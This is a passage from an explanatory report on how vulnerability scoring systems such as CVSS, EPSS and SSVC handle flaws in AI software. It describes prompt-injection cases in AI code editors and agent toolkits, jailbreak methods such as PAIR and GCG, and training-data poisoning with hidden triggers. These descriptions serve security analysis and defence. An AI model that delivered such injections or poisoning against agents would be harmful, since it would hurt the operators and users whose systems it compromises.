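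- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1 = 0.8064
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18
- Base score = 5.18 + 1.18 = 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4

That matches the published score, which is in the medium band. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers with it, in a short code called a vector string. GitLab's string begins with CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:H, which stands for version 3.1, a network attack vector and high attack complexity. The string is more useful than the number because a reader who disagrees with one answer can change it and recalculate the score.

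Version 3.1 also has two optional groups of metrics for adjusting the base score. The three temporal metrics cover the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. Each multiplies the score by a number between 0.91 and 1. GitLab's official fix, for instance, would lower the score from 6.4 to 6.1. Together, the three can lower a score by at most about a fifth.

Environmental metrics let a user replace any base answer with one that fits their installation, and give more or less weight to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The GitLab flaw scores 7.1 at a company where a leak of private issues would be catastrophic, and 5.6 at one where it would do only limited harm. FIRST recommends these adjustments, but the user has to make them, and suppliers typically publish only the base score.

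### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the scope metric with a second set of impact metrics. Under version 3.1, if a flaw affected both the vulnerable component and something beyond it, the scorer rated only the more severe impact. Version 4.0 has separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent" systems the attack reaches.

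CVSS version 4.0 suits agents fairly well because it can record harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. Suppose a malicious web page makes a research agent delete files from a company's shared storage. The score can show that the agent itself was unharmed but that the storage had a serious loss of integrity and availability. The scorer still has to decide where one system ends and another begins. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, so an agent's private memory would be part of the vulnerable system, but the shared storage would not.

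The new version also splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers defences the attacker must get around, such as a randomised memory layout. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that happen to make an attack harder, such as the need to win a race between two operations. User interaction now has a middle value, passive, for when the victim only views a page or runs a program. The value is active if the victim imports a file or dismisses a warning.

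The largest change is to the calculation. FIRST's group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 classes of similar severity. Experts compared combinations representing each class, and the group used their judgements to rank the classes. The group then set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical to be consistent with version 3, and spread the classes over the scores within each band. A scorer, or more likely a web calculator, now looks up the class in a table. The table gives the score for the most severe combinations in the class, and milder ones score slightly lower.

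GCVE's page has a prompt-injection example, CVE-2025-36730, in the AI code editor Windsurf. An attacker could hide instructions in a file's name, which the editor then added to the user's prompt. The security company Tenable scored the attack as local, with low complexity, no special requirements and no privileges needed. The victim must interact actively, the three impacts on Windsurf are low, and no other system is affected. The most severe combinations in this vulnerability's class include a network attack that needs only passive interaction. Local access is two steps milder than network access, and active interaction is one step milder than passive. The calculator deducts points for those three steps, giving a score of 4.6.

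Version 4.0 reduces the old temporal metrics to a single threat metric, exploit maturity, which depends on whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published code that shows how. If nobody fills it in, it defaults to the value for a flaw under attack, so threat information can only lower a score. The importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability to the user likewise defaults to high. Other details of the user's environment can raise or lower the score.

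Because of these defaults, a scorer who fills in only the base metrics can reach just 36 of the 270 classes, by the definitions in FIRST's tables. The other 234 require information about current attacks or a particular installation. FIRST wants people to label scores by the metrics used, with CVSS-B for base metrics alone and CVSS-BTE for scores that also use threat and environmental metrics. Suppliers and the NVD typically provide only CVSS-B scores.

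One of the environmental options is safety, which a user can select when an attack on a system's integrity or availability could predictably cause a major injury or a death. Suppose a hospital connects a document-reading assistant to its medication orders, and an injected instruction could change a dose. The hospital can record the danger to patients, which will affect its score. A law firm that uses the same assistant to sort contracts would have no reason to select the safety option.

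Suppliers can also report a safety effect, but only as a supplemental metric, which does not affect the score. The other supplemental metrics cover whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, how the system recovers, how much an attacker gains from one success, how much effort a response takes and how urgent the supplier considers the flaw. All six are optional, and FIRST warns that a missing safety value does not mean there is no danger.

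### AI flaws that CVSS describes well

Some of the most serious flaws in AI software are conventional enough for CVSS to describe them accurately. PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, had one in the function that loads weights from a file. A weights file in the pickle format can contain instructions, so PyTorch offers a setting, "weights_only", that is supposed to restrict loading to numbers and other harmless data. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a doctored file run an attacker's commands even with this setting on. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

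The flaw scores 9.3 under version 4.0, based on the same answers that give the document converter 9.8 under version 3.1. The score is useful here because the attack works reliably and gives the attacker control of the machine, so an administrator who sees "critical" is right to upgrade.

The assumption that the attack needs no help from another person is debatable. It is reasonable for a website that automatically loads the models its users upload, but when a developer downloads a model and opens it on a laptop, the attack is closer to FIRST's examples of a local attack with user interaction. Scoring it that way would lower the version 3.1 score to 7.8, which is high but no longer critical. FIRST assumes a reasonable worst case, which favours the higher score.

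A flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications around language models, is less like an ordinary software flaw but still fits CVSS. LangChain can save its internal objects as text and later turn them back into objects. It marks these objects with the key "lc", but before the fix for CVE-2025-68664, it did not properly distinguish them from user data containing the same key. An attacker could therefore supply data that LangChain would later load as a trusted object, and use this to obtain secrets such as the passwords that programs use to reach other services. The data could come from a model's output, so an attacker could supply it through prompt injection.

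The score is 9.3 under version 3.1. The attack works over a network with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Scope changes, confidentiality impact is high, integrity impact is low and availability is unaffected. These ratings give an impact of 4.72 and an exploitability of 3.89. Multiplying their sum by 1.08 gives 9.29, which is rounded up to 9.3. A language model may deliver the attack, but the mistake is in code that converts data, where programmers could fix it. CVSS is much harder to apply when the fault is in the model's own behavior.

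### How far scorers disagree

CERT.dk's *fkie_cve-2024-3303* (2025) lists two scores for the GitLab flaw, 6.4 from GitLab and 5.7 from the NVD. Both are medium and only 0.7 apart, but GitLab and the NVD disagreed widely on two of the inputs. GitLab rated attack complexity and integrity impact as high, while the NVD analyst rated attack complexity as low and found no impact on integrity.

The first difference raises the score and the second lowers it, so they mostly cancel out. The NVD's score would have been 7.3, in the high band, if the analyst had differed from GitLab only on complexity, and 4.8 if they had differed only on integrity. Comparing only the totals therefore understates how differently the scorers assessed the flaw.

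The NVD's integrity score fits the public description better than GitLab's, since the description mentions reading a private issue but not changing anything. However, GitLab may have known more, because NVD analysts use only public material and their entry marks the original bug-bounty report as closed to outsiders. Attack complexity is hard to judge for any attack that works only some of the time.

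Scorers also disagree about ordinary software. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares the security company Zscaler's ratings with the NVD's on each metric. For CVE-2023-28799, they differ on five of the eight metrics. Zscaler considered the attack complex and thought the attacker would need some privileges, while the NVD analyst found no evidence of either. The analyst did think a user would have to take a step such as clicking a link, and considered the leaked information less sensitive than Zscaler had.

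In both of these cases, the supplier rated the damage as worse than the NVD did. Two cases can't rule out that suppliers tend to play down flaws in their own products, but they do suggest that many disagreements have more innocent causes, such as access to different evidence or different readings of a definition.

A survey published in 2023 by Julia Wunder and colleagues supports the second explanation. They asked 196 CVSS users to score vulnerabilities and found that users scored some metrics inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already scored in the first survey. Most participants knew about such problems and still considered CVSS useful. Prompt injection is newer than the flaws in the survey, and scorers have had less practice with it, so there is little reason to expect them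 to agree more.

Even a single organisation's assessments can be hard to reconcile. Salesforce published CVE-2025-10875, a prompt-injection flaw in the programming tool Anypoint Code Builder, without a CVSS score. CISA added a score of 6.5, based on low impacts on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. It also rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" under a separate scheme for deciding what to fix first. If an attacker gains total control, all three CVSS impacts should be high and the score should be 9.8. Salesforce names the affected versions but otherwise says only that the flaw "allows Code Injection", so it is hard to tell from the record which assessment is right.

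### Who supplies the scores now

FIRST expects the organisation that maintains a product, or someone acting for it, to supply the base score. In practice, a score may come from the CNA, CISA or the NVD. The NVD used to provide its own score for every record, so anyone can compare GitLab's scores with the NVD's.

NIST stopped routinely providing a separate score on 15 April 2026, when it adopted its priority list. An analyst who notices an unsupported score while working on a record can still replace it, and anyone can ask NIST for a separate score by email. But a user has to suspect that a score is wrong before asking for another, and someone who read only GitLab's record would have little reason to suspect the disagreement over its flaw.

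NIST also moved its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024, into a category called "Not Scheduled". The backlog included every unenriched record that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026. Analysts may return to these records as resources allow, starting with those that meet the new criteria. None of them concerned a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always dealt with that list first. NIST now aims to enrich a record within one business day after CISA adds the flaw to the list.

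NIST used to reanalyse every enriched record that was later modified. It now reanalyses a record only if it knows of a change that materially affects NIST's data. This could matter for AI flaws because a supplier may learn only after publication that an attack also works on other versions or through another tool.

Many AI libraries may fall outside the priorities. That depends largely on what counts as critical software, which NIST defines mainly by its role in security. Software qualifies if it runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or physical equipment, or performs a function critical to trust. Software that depends directly on a component with one of these attributes also qualifies.

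The categories listed in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) include identity and password management systems, operating systems, and the software that runs virtual machines and containers. A library that formats prompts or connects a model to a calendar doesn't resemble any of these, and it normally runs with the surrounding application's privileges. A server that gives models direct access to a company's processors fits these categories better. Widely used libraries such as PyTorch may also qualify through federal use. Small, new libraries are the most likely to be left out, and developers of AI applications use many of them.

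Suppose a three-person project publishes a library that lets agents read spreadsheets, and a researcher finds that a doctored spreadsheet can run commands. The project's CNA publishes a record without a score. The NVD lists the flaw, usually within an hour, but doesn't schedule it for enrichment. Unless CISA adds a score, a company that patches everything scored above 7.0 has no score to compare with that threshold.

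The record may also lack the standard product names that NVD analysts normally add. Some scanners use these names to match flaws to installed software, so they could miss the library even if the CNA supplied a score. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not cover every flaw with a potentially high impact. It invites people to request enrichment of records it has passed over, but someone would first have to notice the spreadsheet library.

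### More records than analysts can read

The number of new CVE records helps explain NIST's decision. Infosecurity Magazine reported 48,171 new CVEs for 2025. In the spring of 2026, Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 for the year. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the actual number had passed 67,000 by mid-September and that the forecast for the year had risen to 96,000, about twice the 2025 total. Even if NVD analysts matched their record output of nearly 42,000 enriched CVEs, they would cover only about 44% of the 96,000.

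O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth to the same AI-assisted bug hunting that has added to CNAs' workload. Analysts now have to divide their time between prompt-injection records and a much larger number of reports about memory errors and faulty login pages. The increase doesn't mean that AI products have become less secure.

CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, has responded with a white paper, *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. O'Flaherty reports that it proposes changes to governance, participation in the programme, data infrastructure and the content of CVE records. The content of the records affects scores most directly. For example, a fuller record for the Salesforce flaw might have shown whether the injected code could take over the whole tool or only alter a few files.

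On 12 August 2026, NIST also asked for advice on modernising the NVD, in a request for information with 30 questions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It accepted answers until 13 October. NIST argued that periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repairs were becoming inadequate. According to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), by the standards organisation ANSI, one question was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an "AI-driven environment". That phrase could cover flaws in AI products, but most of NIST's stated concerns are about AI as a tool for finding, exploiting and managing flaws of all kinds.

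NIST has also begun to automate the analysts' work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records and that NIST plans to release publicly. *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a 17 September session on a workflow in which AI agents do some of the enrichment, including early results from its use at the NVD.

Automation could score many of the records that NIST has set aside. The scores would probably be more consistent, since a program can apply one reading of "high complexity" to every record. It is harder to establish whether they would be more accurate, because they can only be compared with the scores of humans, who disagree among themselves. The program would also have to work from the same public descriptions as the analysts. If it scored "allows Code Injection" as a low impact on integrity, it could repeat that mistake across thousands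 of records.

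## Where CVSS fails to describe the behaviour of models

An automated scorer would have to answer the same questions as a human analyst. When the fault lies in a model's own behaviour, some of those questions have several defensible answers and others have none.

### Attack complexity

In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is either low or high, and low means the attacker can expect the attack to work every time. But an attack on a model usually works only some of the time, at a rate anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

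Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak private messages in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

- 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who can send 100 emails unnoticed will probably get the messages, while one who can risk only a single email will almost certainly fail. The CVSS score is the same for both attackers. The scorer has to rate attack complexity as either high or low, which gives a score of 5.9 or 7.5 respectively if the only impact is a high loss of confidentiality. An attack that works 60% of the time would probably also be rated as high complexity and score 5.9, although a single email would be 30 times as likely to succeed.

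The 87% figure is wrong if the attempts are not independent. Some assistants always produce the same output for the same input, so sending them an identical email 100 times is no better than sending it once. The 2% may also be an average over different assistants. If half of them leak in 4% of attempts and the other half never do, 100 emails to one assistant chosen at random have only a 49% chance of success. Even if every attempt is independent and has a 2% chance of success, an operator who blocks the sender after ten failures limits the attacker's overall chance to about 18%.

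Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. PAIR, a jailbreak from 2023, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and often succeeds within twenty queries. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, recommend adding success rates to scoring systems, partly because a jailbreak that fails on one query may succeed over several. They admit that the rates are hard to measure.

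Version 4.0 helps a little because its attack requirements metric covers attacks that may have to be launched several times against the same target. A scorer can therefore record that the email attack is unreliable, but this metric also has only two values.

Scorers can also be unsure whose effort to rate. GCG, another attack from 2023, uses the internal calculations of an open model to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a forbidden request. The search takes expertise and computing power, but anyone can paste in the finished string, and some strings also work on other models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rate GCG as high complexity, which fits the search better than the pasting. Since CVSS scorers are supposed to assume that the attacker already knows the flaw, a low rating would be at least as defensible.

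### Attack vector and privileges

The malicious email is easy to score on these two metrics. The attacker works over a network and needs no privileges, because anyone can send an email. However, the damage depends mostly on the assistant's own permissions, which the attacker in effect gains. The privileges metric is "none" whether the assistant can only read newsletters or can also transfer money.

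The assistant's permissions affect the impact ratings, but the supplier has to rate a reasonable worst case for all customers, so it will probably assume broad permissions. A company that has given its assistant few permissions gets the same base score as everyone else and has to correct it with environmental metrics.

Attacks through training data are hard to score in CVSS. Suppose someone posts a poisoned web page in 2024, a developer collects it in 2025, and a company installs the model trained on it in 2026. The poisoner has never contacted the company's system. A scorer could set Attack Vector to Network, because the page was on the web, or to Local, if the realistic route is through someone with access to the training files. The person who later types the trigger may not be the poisoner and may have different access, but CVSS allows only one value per metric.

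Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three language models to score attacks with CVSS, and their ratings differed for Best-of-Venom, an attack that adds poisoned examples to the human preference data developers use to steer a model. Two of the models rated it as a local attack that needs high privileges, while the third rated it as a network attack that needs no privileges.

### User interaction

The classic case of user interaction is a victim who opens an attachment. Now an agent may do the opening.

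Suppose an agent reads the files in a shared folder every night, and one file contains an injected instruction. No human takes part, so the CVSS User Interaction metric, taken literally, is "None". But the agent has the same role as the deceived employee in an ordinary phishing attack, and like the employee, it may or may not act on what it reads.

If an employee asks the agent to summarise the file, the User Interaction metric becomes "required". For a low-complexity injection that leaks confidential data, this lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5. The difference in danger may be much smaller, because people often ask agents to summarise files. The "passive" value in version 4.0 fits this case better, since the victim is doing something routine.

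If the user has to approve each action through a consent request, CVSS 4.0 would class the user interaction as active, which lowers the score. The lower score is fair if users read the requests, but someone who has approved fifty harmless ones that morning may well approve the next without reading it.

### Impact

The CVSS base score is 0 if an attack has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, however much harm follows. An AI medical assistant may miss a dangerous combination of drugs, or a chatbot may give someone with an eating disorder tips for losing weight faster. In both cases the data stays private and unaltered, and the service keeps running.

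CVSS also leaves out financial loss. In *prompt flooding*, an attacker sends a model large numbers of requests to run up the operator's bill. If the cloud provider automatically adds capacity, users notice nothing and availability is unaffected. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a study of risks in healthcare systems, lists prompt flooding among the behaviours that CVSS 3.1 has no native way to represent, along with agents that get caught in loops of tool calls.

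One reply is that a wrong output is itself a loss of integrity. CVSS partly supports this reading, because it defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and a false diagnosis lacks both. Integrity also covers more than altered files, since FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) includes non-repudiation in it, which means that people can't later deny what they did.

The reply works best when an attacker causes the wrong output. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rate the integrity impact of all eight of their evasion attacks as high, which is reasonable. But the rating is the same whether a changed word makes a film review look negative or a cancer report look harmless. Five of the attacks score 7.5 and three score 5.9, and the scores differ only because of attack complexity.

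The study's CVSS ratings of jailbreaks are less consistent. All eight white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's weights, are rated as having a high impact on integrity. The integrity ratings for black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send queries, range from none to high, even though the usual aim is still to make the model produce forbidden text. Under CVSS, PAIR has a high impact on integrity and a low impact on confidentiality. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, which the study also uses, PAIR scores 1 out of 10 for integrity and 8 for confidentiality.

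Some harmful outputs are true. If a jailbroken chatbot gives correct instructions for making a poison, they are dangerous because they are accurate. A biased ranking of job applicants isn't false in the way a forged record is, and there is no unaltered original to compare it with.

If a model's mistakes counted as integrity flaws even when no attacker was involved, every model would have a permanent integrity flaw, because every model makes some mistakes. A security team could not use that to decide what to fix first.

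### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots gave many wrong answers to voters' questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026, without any attacker. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study by the Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR report, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

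The rates were one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told McQue that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web interface.

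A second study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found errors at a similar rate. Of the answers to generic English prompts, 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and a further 16% were incomplete or unclear. Two answers gave the wrong date for Election Day.

A scorer could not fill in even the first CVSS metric for these errors, because it describes how close the attacker has to be, and there is no attacker. The impact metrics would all be "none", which by itself gives a score of 0. Yet if a million voters each asked one such question and 5.9% of the answers were potentially misleading, 59,000 voters would receive one.

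An attacker could cause the same kind of error by planting a false deadline on a web page that a chatbot reads, and the voter would miss the deadline just as if the chatbot had made the error without an attack. A scorer might then rate this as a network attack with low complexity, no privileges needed, user interaction required and a low impact on integrity, which gives a score of 4.3.

### Models that change

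CVSS base metrics describe characteristics that stay the same over time. This is reasonable for installed software, since version 4.1 of the document converter will have the same flaw next year. But a company that hosts a model can change its weights, system prompt, filters or data sources overnight without changing the product name. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, cites earlier work on how poorly CVSS suits systems whose weaknesses change in this way.

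The voting study may have coincided with such a change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, described how the company had strengthened its election safeguards. The next day, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would draw on a database from the non-profit Democracy Works for questions about polling places. Claude may therefore have been a rather different system on the eve of the election than at the start of October, so even an accurate error rate for October could be wrong for Election Day.

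Repairs are also hard to record. Suppose a supplier retrains a model and cuts the success rate of an attack from 20% to 1%. An attacker who gets one attempt is now much less likely to succeed, but one who gets 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, down from near certainty.

CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric for the state of the fix, but "official fix" would overstate what the retraining achieved and "unavailable" would ignore it. FIRST dropped that metric from version 4.0, so a scorer using it has no field for a partial repair.

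### Scores for 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried to test how well existing systems rate attacks on language models. They took 56 attacks from the research literature, eight for each of seven types: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, extraction, poisoning, and inference attacks, which reveal whether a particular text was in the training data.

Each attack was rated with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five scores, each out of 10, for factors such as damage and reproducibility. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in one of four levels of urgency.

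GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity scored the attacks separately. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the models' reasoning, questioned them about apparent mistakes and averaged the three answers for each metric. They had to explain to Llama, for example, that the attacker's own typing doesn't count as user interaction.

They then measured how much the answers varied within each type of attack. For DREAD and OWASP, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. CVSS and SSVC answers are categories, so they used entropy for those, which is 0 if all eight attacks have the same answer and 1 if four have one answer and four have another.

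The CVSS metrics varied little across the 56 attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of them, and none affected availability. The 16 extraction and inference attacks differ only in complexity, so each scores either 6.8 or 8.6. The published CVSS scores for all 56 run from 5.3 to 9.3, with an average of 7.4 and a standard deviation of about 1. SSVC put 47 of the 56 in its most urgent category, which would not help a supplier decide which to address first.

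Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for such attacks, and that attack complexity is the only CVSS metric that varies enough to be useful. But in their own table, privileges required (entropy 1.00) and scope (0.95) varied more than attack complexity (0.81) among the poisoning attacks.

The larger problem with this conclusion is the lack of a comparison group of ordinary flaws. Eight SQL injection flaws in websites would probably also share a network vector and have similar impacts, and nobody would conclude that CVSS can't describe SQL injection. Comparing attacks within a type also makes uniform answers likely, because attacks that extract data all affect confidentiality.

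The choice of attacks also affects the results in other ways. Under SSVC, 53 of the 56 attacks had a proof of concept, as expected of attacks from research papers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a later review that also uses CVSS 3.1, covers a different mix. Five of its attacks score from 4.3 to 7.4, all five affect availability, and one requires physical access.

The scorers probably also reduced the variation. GPT-4o gave identical CVSS answers for six of the eight poisoning attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed such repetition elsewhere and asked GPT-4o for more distinct ratings, which may have created differences that the attacks didn't justify.

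Averaging the three models' answers hid large disagreements between them. For TrojLLM, an attack that inserts hidden triggers into prompts, the models' individual scores were 5.9, 7.7 and 10, and the combined answers gave 7.5. For Best-of-Venom, two models rated the privileges required as high and one as none, so the average was "low", a rating none of them had chosen. Its final score of 5.3 is below all three individual scores.

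Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine older CVEs, and the models' CVSS answers matched the NVD's exactly for seven of them. However, those scores had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. A later paper, *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), tested language models on more than 31,000 CVE entries and found that they tend to get many of the same entries wrong, so combining models helps only marginally. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of bug-bounty reports, GPT-4o was only 49.58% accurate on CVSS severity, though newer models may do better.

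Four of the 56 published CVSS scores are also calculated incorrectly from the answers printed beside them. One black-box jailbreak has a score of 5.4, but its answers give 3.7, and two others have 7.2 where the formula gives 5.8. With the correct figures, the scores would run from 3.7 to 9.3, a wider range than the published one. *Narratives Mislead* recommends that a model supply only the answers and leave the calculation to the formula, which would have prevented these errors.

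The study can't show which system separates attacks best, either, because entropy and the coefficient of variation are on different scales. The coefficient also exaggerates differences between small numbers. For example, OWASP's availability ratings for the evasion attacks are all 0 or 1 and have a coefficient above 50%, while DREAD's damage ratings for the same attacks range from 6 to 9 and have a coefficient of about 13%.

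Mansour Bahar and Wazan chose CVSS 3.1 because it was still the most widely used version, so their results may not apply to 4.0. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* also uses 3.1, partly for the same reason, although it describes 4.0 as better suited to services that many customers share. In a fairer test, experienced analysts would use version 4.0 to score a mix of AI flaws and ordinary flaws. Until someone runs one, the scores for the 56 attacks are better evidence that scorers lack shared rules for applying CVSS to models than that the formula can't tell attacks apart.

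### What CVSS was meant to measure

A good defence of CVSS against some of these criticisms is that it was never meant to measure risk. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* explicitly warns that it measures severity. By that standard, a score of 0 is acceptable for the voting answers because there was no vulnerability to rate, but it does not mean the answers were harmless.

Version 4.0 also covers some harm outside computer systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes human safety among the "subsequent systems" an attack can affect, so a hospital can count the danger to its patients. But the safety values cover only physical injury and death, so they can't be used to score a lost vote or an unfair rejection.

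This defence doesn't extend to attack complexity. CVSS is supposed to rate, in part, how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, and neither "low" nor "high" describes an attack that works 2% of the time. FIRST has a framework for adding metrics to version 4.0, so someone could publish an extension for success rates. In the meantime, a supplier can state the rate in its advisory, along with the number of attempts and the model version tested.

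## From the severity of a flaw to the risk of a deployment

A company reading an advisory can't tell from an attack's success rate how much harm a successful attack would do to it. That depends on what the company uses the system for and what it has connected to the system. Security teams have the same problem with ordinary software, and have several tools for working out which flaws matter most to them. Some of these tools also work for AI flaws, but two of the best known depend on a CVE identifier.

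### Adjusting the score for one installation

A user who fills in the CVSS environmental metrics can give the same flaw a very different score from the supplier's. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes a flaw with a base score of 9.3 that gives an attacker complete control of a network device. If a firewall keeps the device off the internet, the user can change the attack vector from network to adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.7. If a system that recognises and blocks such attempts makes the attack more complex, the score falls to 7.7. If the attacker also needs an administrator's privileges and the active help of a user, it falls to 5.4. Further safeguards that reduce all three impacts to low bring it down to 1.0, and if nobody has reported an exploit, it falls to 0.1.

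To make these changes, a user has to know where each machine is on the network, what protects it and what it is for. FIRST suggests getting this information from an inventory of the company's equipment, even an incomplete one, and checking that a safeguard works before counting it. Its example of a machine with low security requirements is a screen that shows a cafeteria's menu. The menu is public, a false one does little harm, and people can ask the staff if the screen fails.

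### Predicting and recording attacks

Attackers may never try to exploit a flaw, even a severe one. According to FIRST, only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, far fewer than the default in CVSS 4.0 implies. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit a given published CVE in the next 30 days.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes a machine-learning model that uses information about a flaw, such as its type and whether someone has published code that exploits it. The model also uses a daily record of attacks from intrusion sensors and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. The developers train it on 12 months of data and test it on the next two months. The scores are free and come out daily, so a user needs only a list of the CVEs on its own machines.

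FIRST compared two rules for choosing what to fix, using 139,473 CVEs that had a CVSS 3 score on 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors detected attacks on 3,852 of them.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws among them | Attacked flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4.0%) | 686 |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65.2%) | 1,417 |

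The EPSS rule requires less than a twentieth of the work but misses twice as many of the attacked flaws. The better choice depends on how many flaws a team can fix. FIRST cites research that most organisations fix 10 to 15% of their open vulnerabilities a month, whereas the CVSS rule selects 57%. FIRST stresses that the EPSS rule's 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a team with more staff could lower it to catch more of the attacked flaws.

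The EPSS model has since improved. Empirical Security, which produces the scores, reported in *Introducing EPSS v4* that a team could cut the share of flaws it fixes from 50.7% to 6% for roughly the same security outcome. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. It scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4, according to the company's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

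An EPSS score estimates the probability that sensors somewhere will detect an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that a particular company has a 30% chance of a break-in. The score is the same for a company that has switched off the vulnerable feature as for one that has left it open to the internet. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes EPSS as a measure of threat and leaves the rest of a risk analysis to other methods.

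The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA started in 2021, is simpler. It lists CVEs that attackers are known to have used, so users can check whether each flaw in their inventory is listed. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because someone has to notice an attack before CISA can list the flaw.

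AI software appears in the catalogue when it has ordinary flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that September's additions included a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that applications use to reach language models from different suppliers. An administrator who runs LiteLLM can look up the CVE, see that attackers are exploiting the flaw, and update the software.

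A company that finds a prompt injection flaw in its own assistant can't use EPSS or CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities to judge how likely attackers are to exploit it. Both sources cover only flaws with CVE identifiers, and this one has none. It would be missing from both even if attackers used it every day, so an empty search result doesn't show that the assistant has no flaws.

### Questions instead of a score

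Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids this problem because its users answer a set of questions instead of calculating a number. Their answers lead through a decision tree to a level of urgency. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published the first version in 2019 as an attempt to improve on CVSS.

CISA publishes answers to three SSVC questions for many CVEs: whether anyone has exploited the flaw or shown how to, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. These answers can distinguish flaws that CVSS rates the same. GCVE lists a prompt-injection flaw in another Salesforce tool, Agentforce Vibes. CISA gave it the same CVSS answers as the flaw in Anypoint Code Builder, so both score 6.5. But CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack on Agentforce Vibes and not the one on Anypoint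 Code Builder. An attacker who can automate an attack can try it on every customer at once, which is a good reason to fix Agentforce Vibes first.

In June 2026, CISA made a version of this method compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for fixing a flaw by four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw's CVE in the KEV catalogue?
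- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

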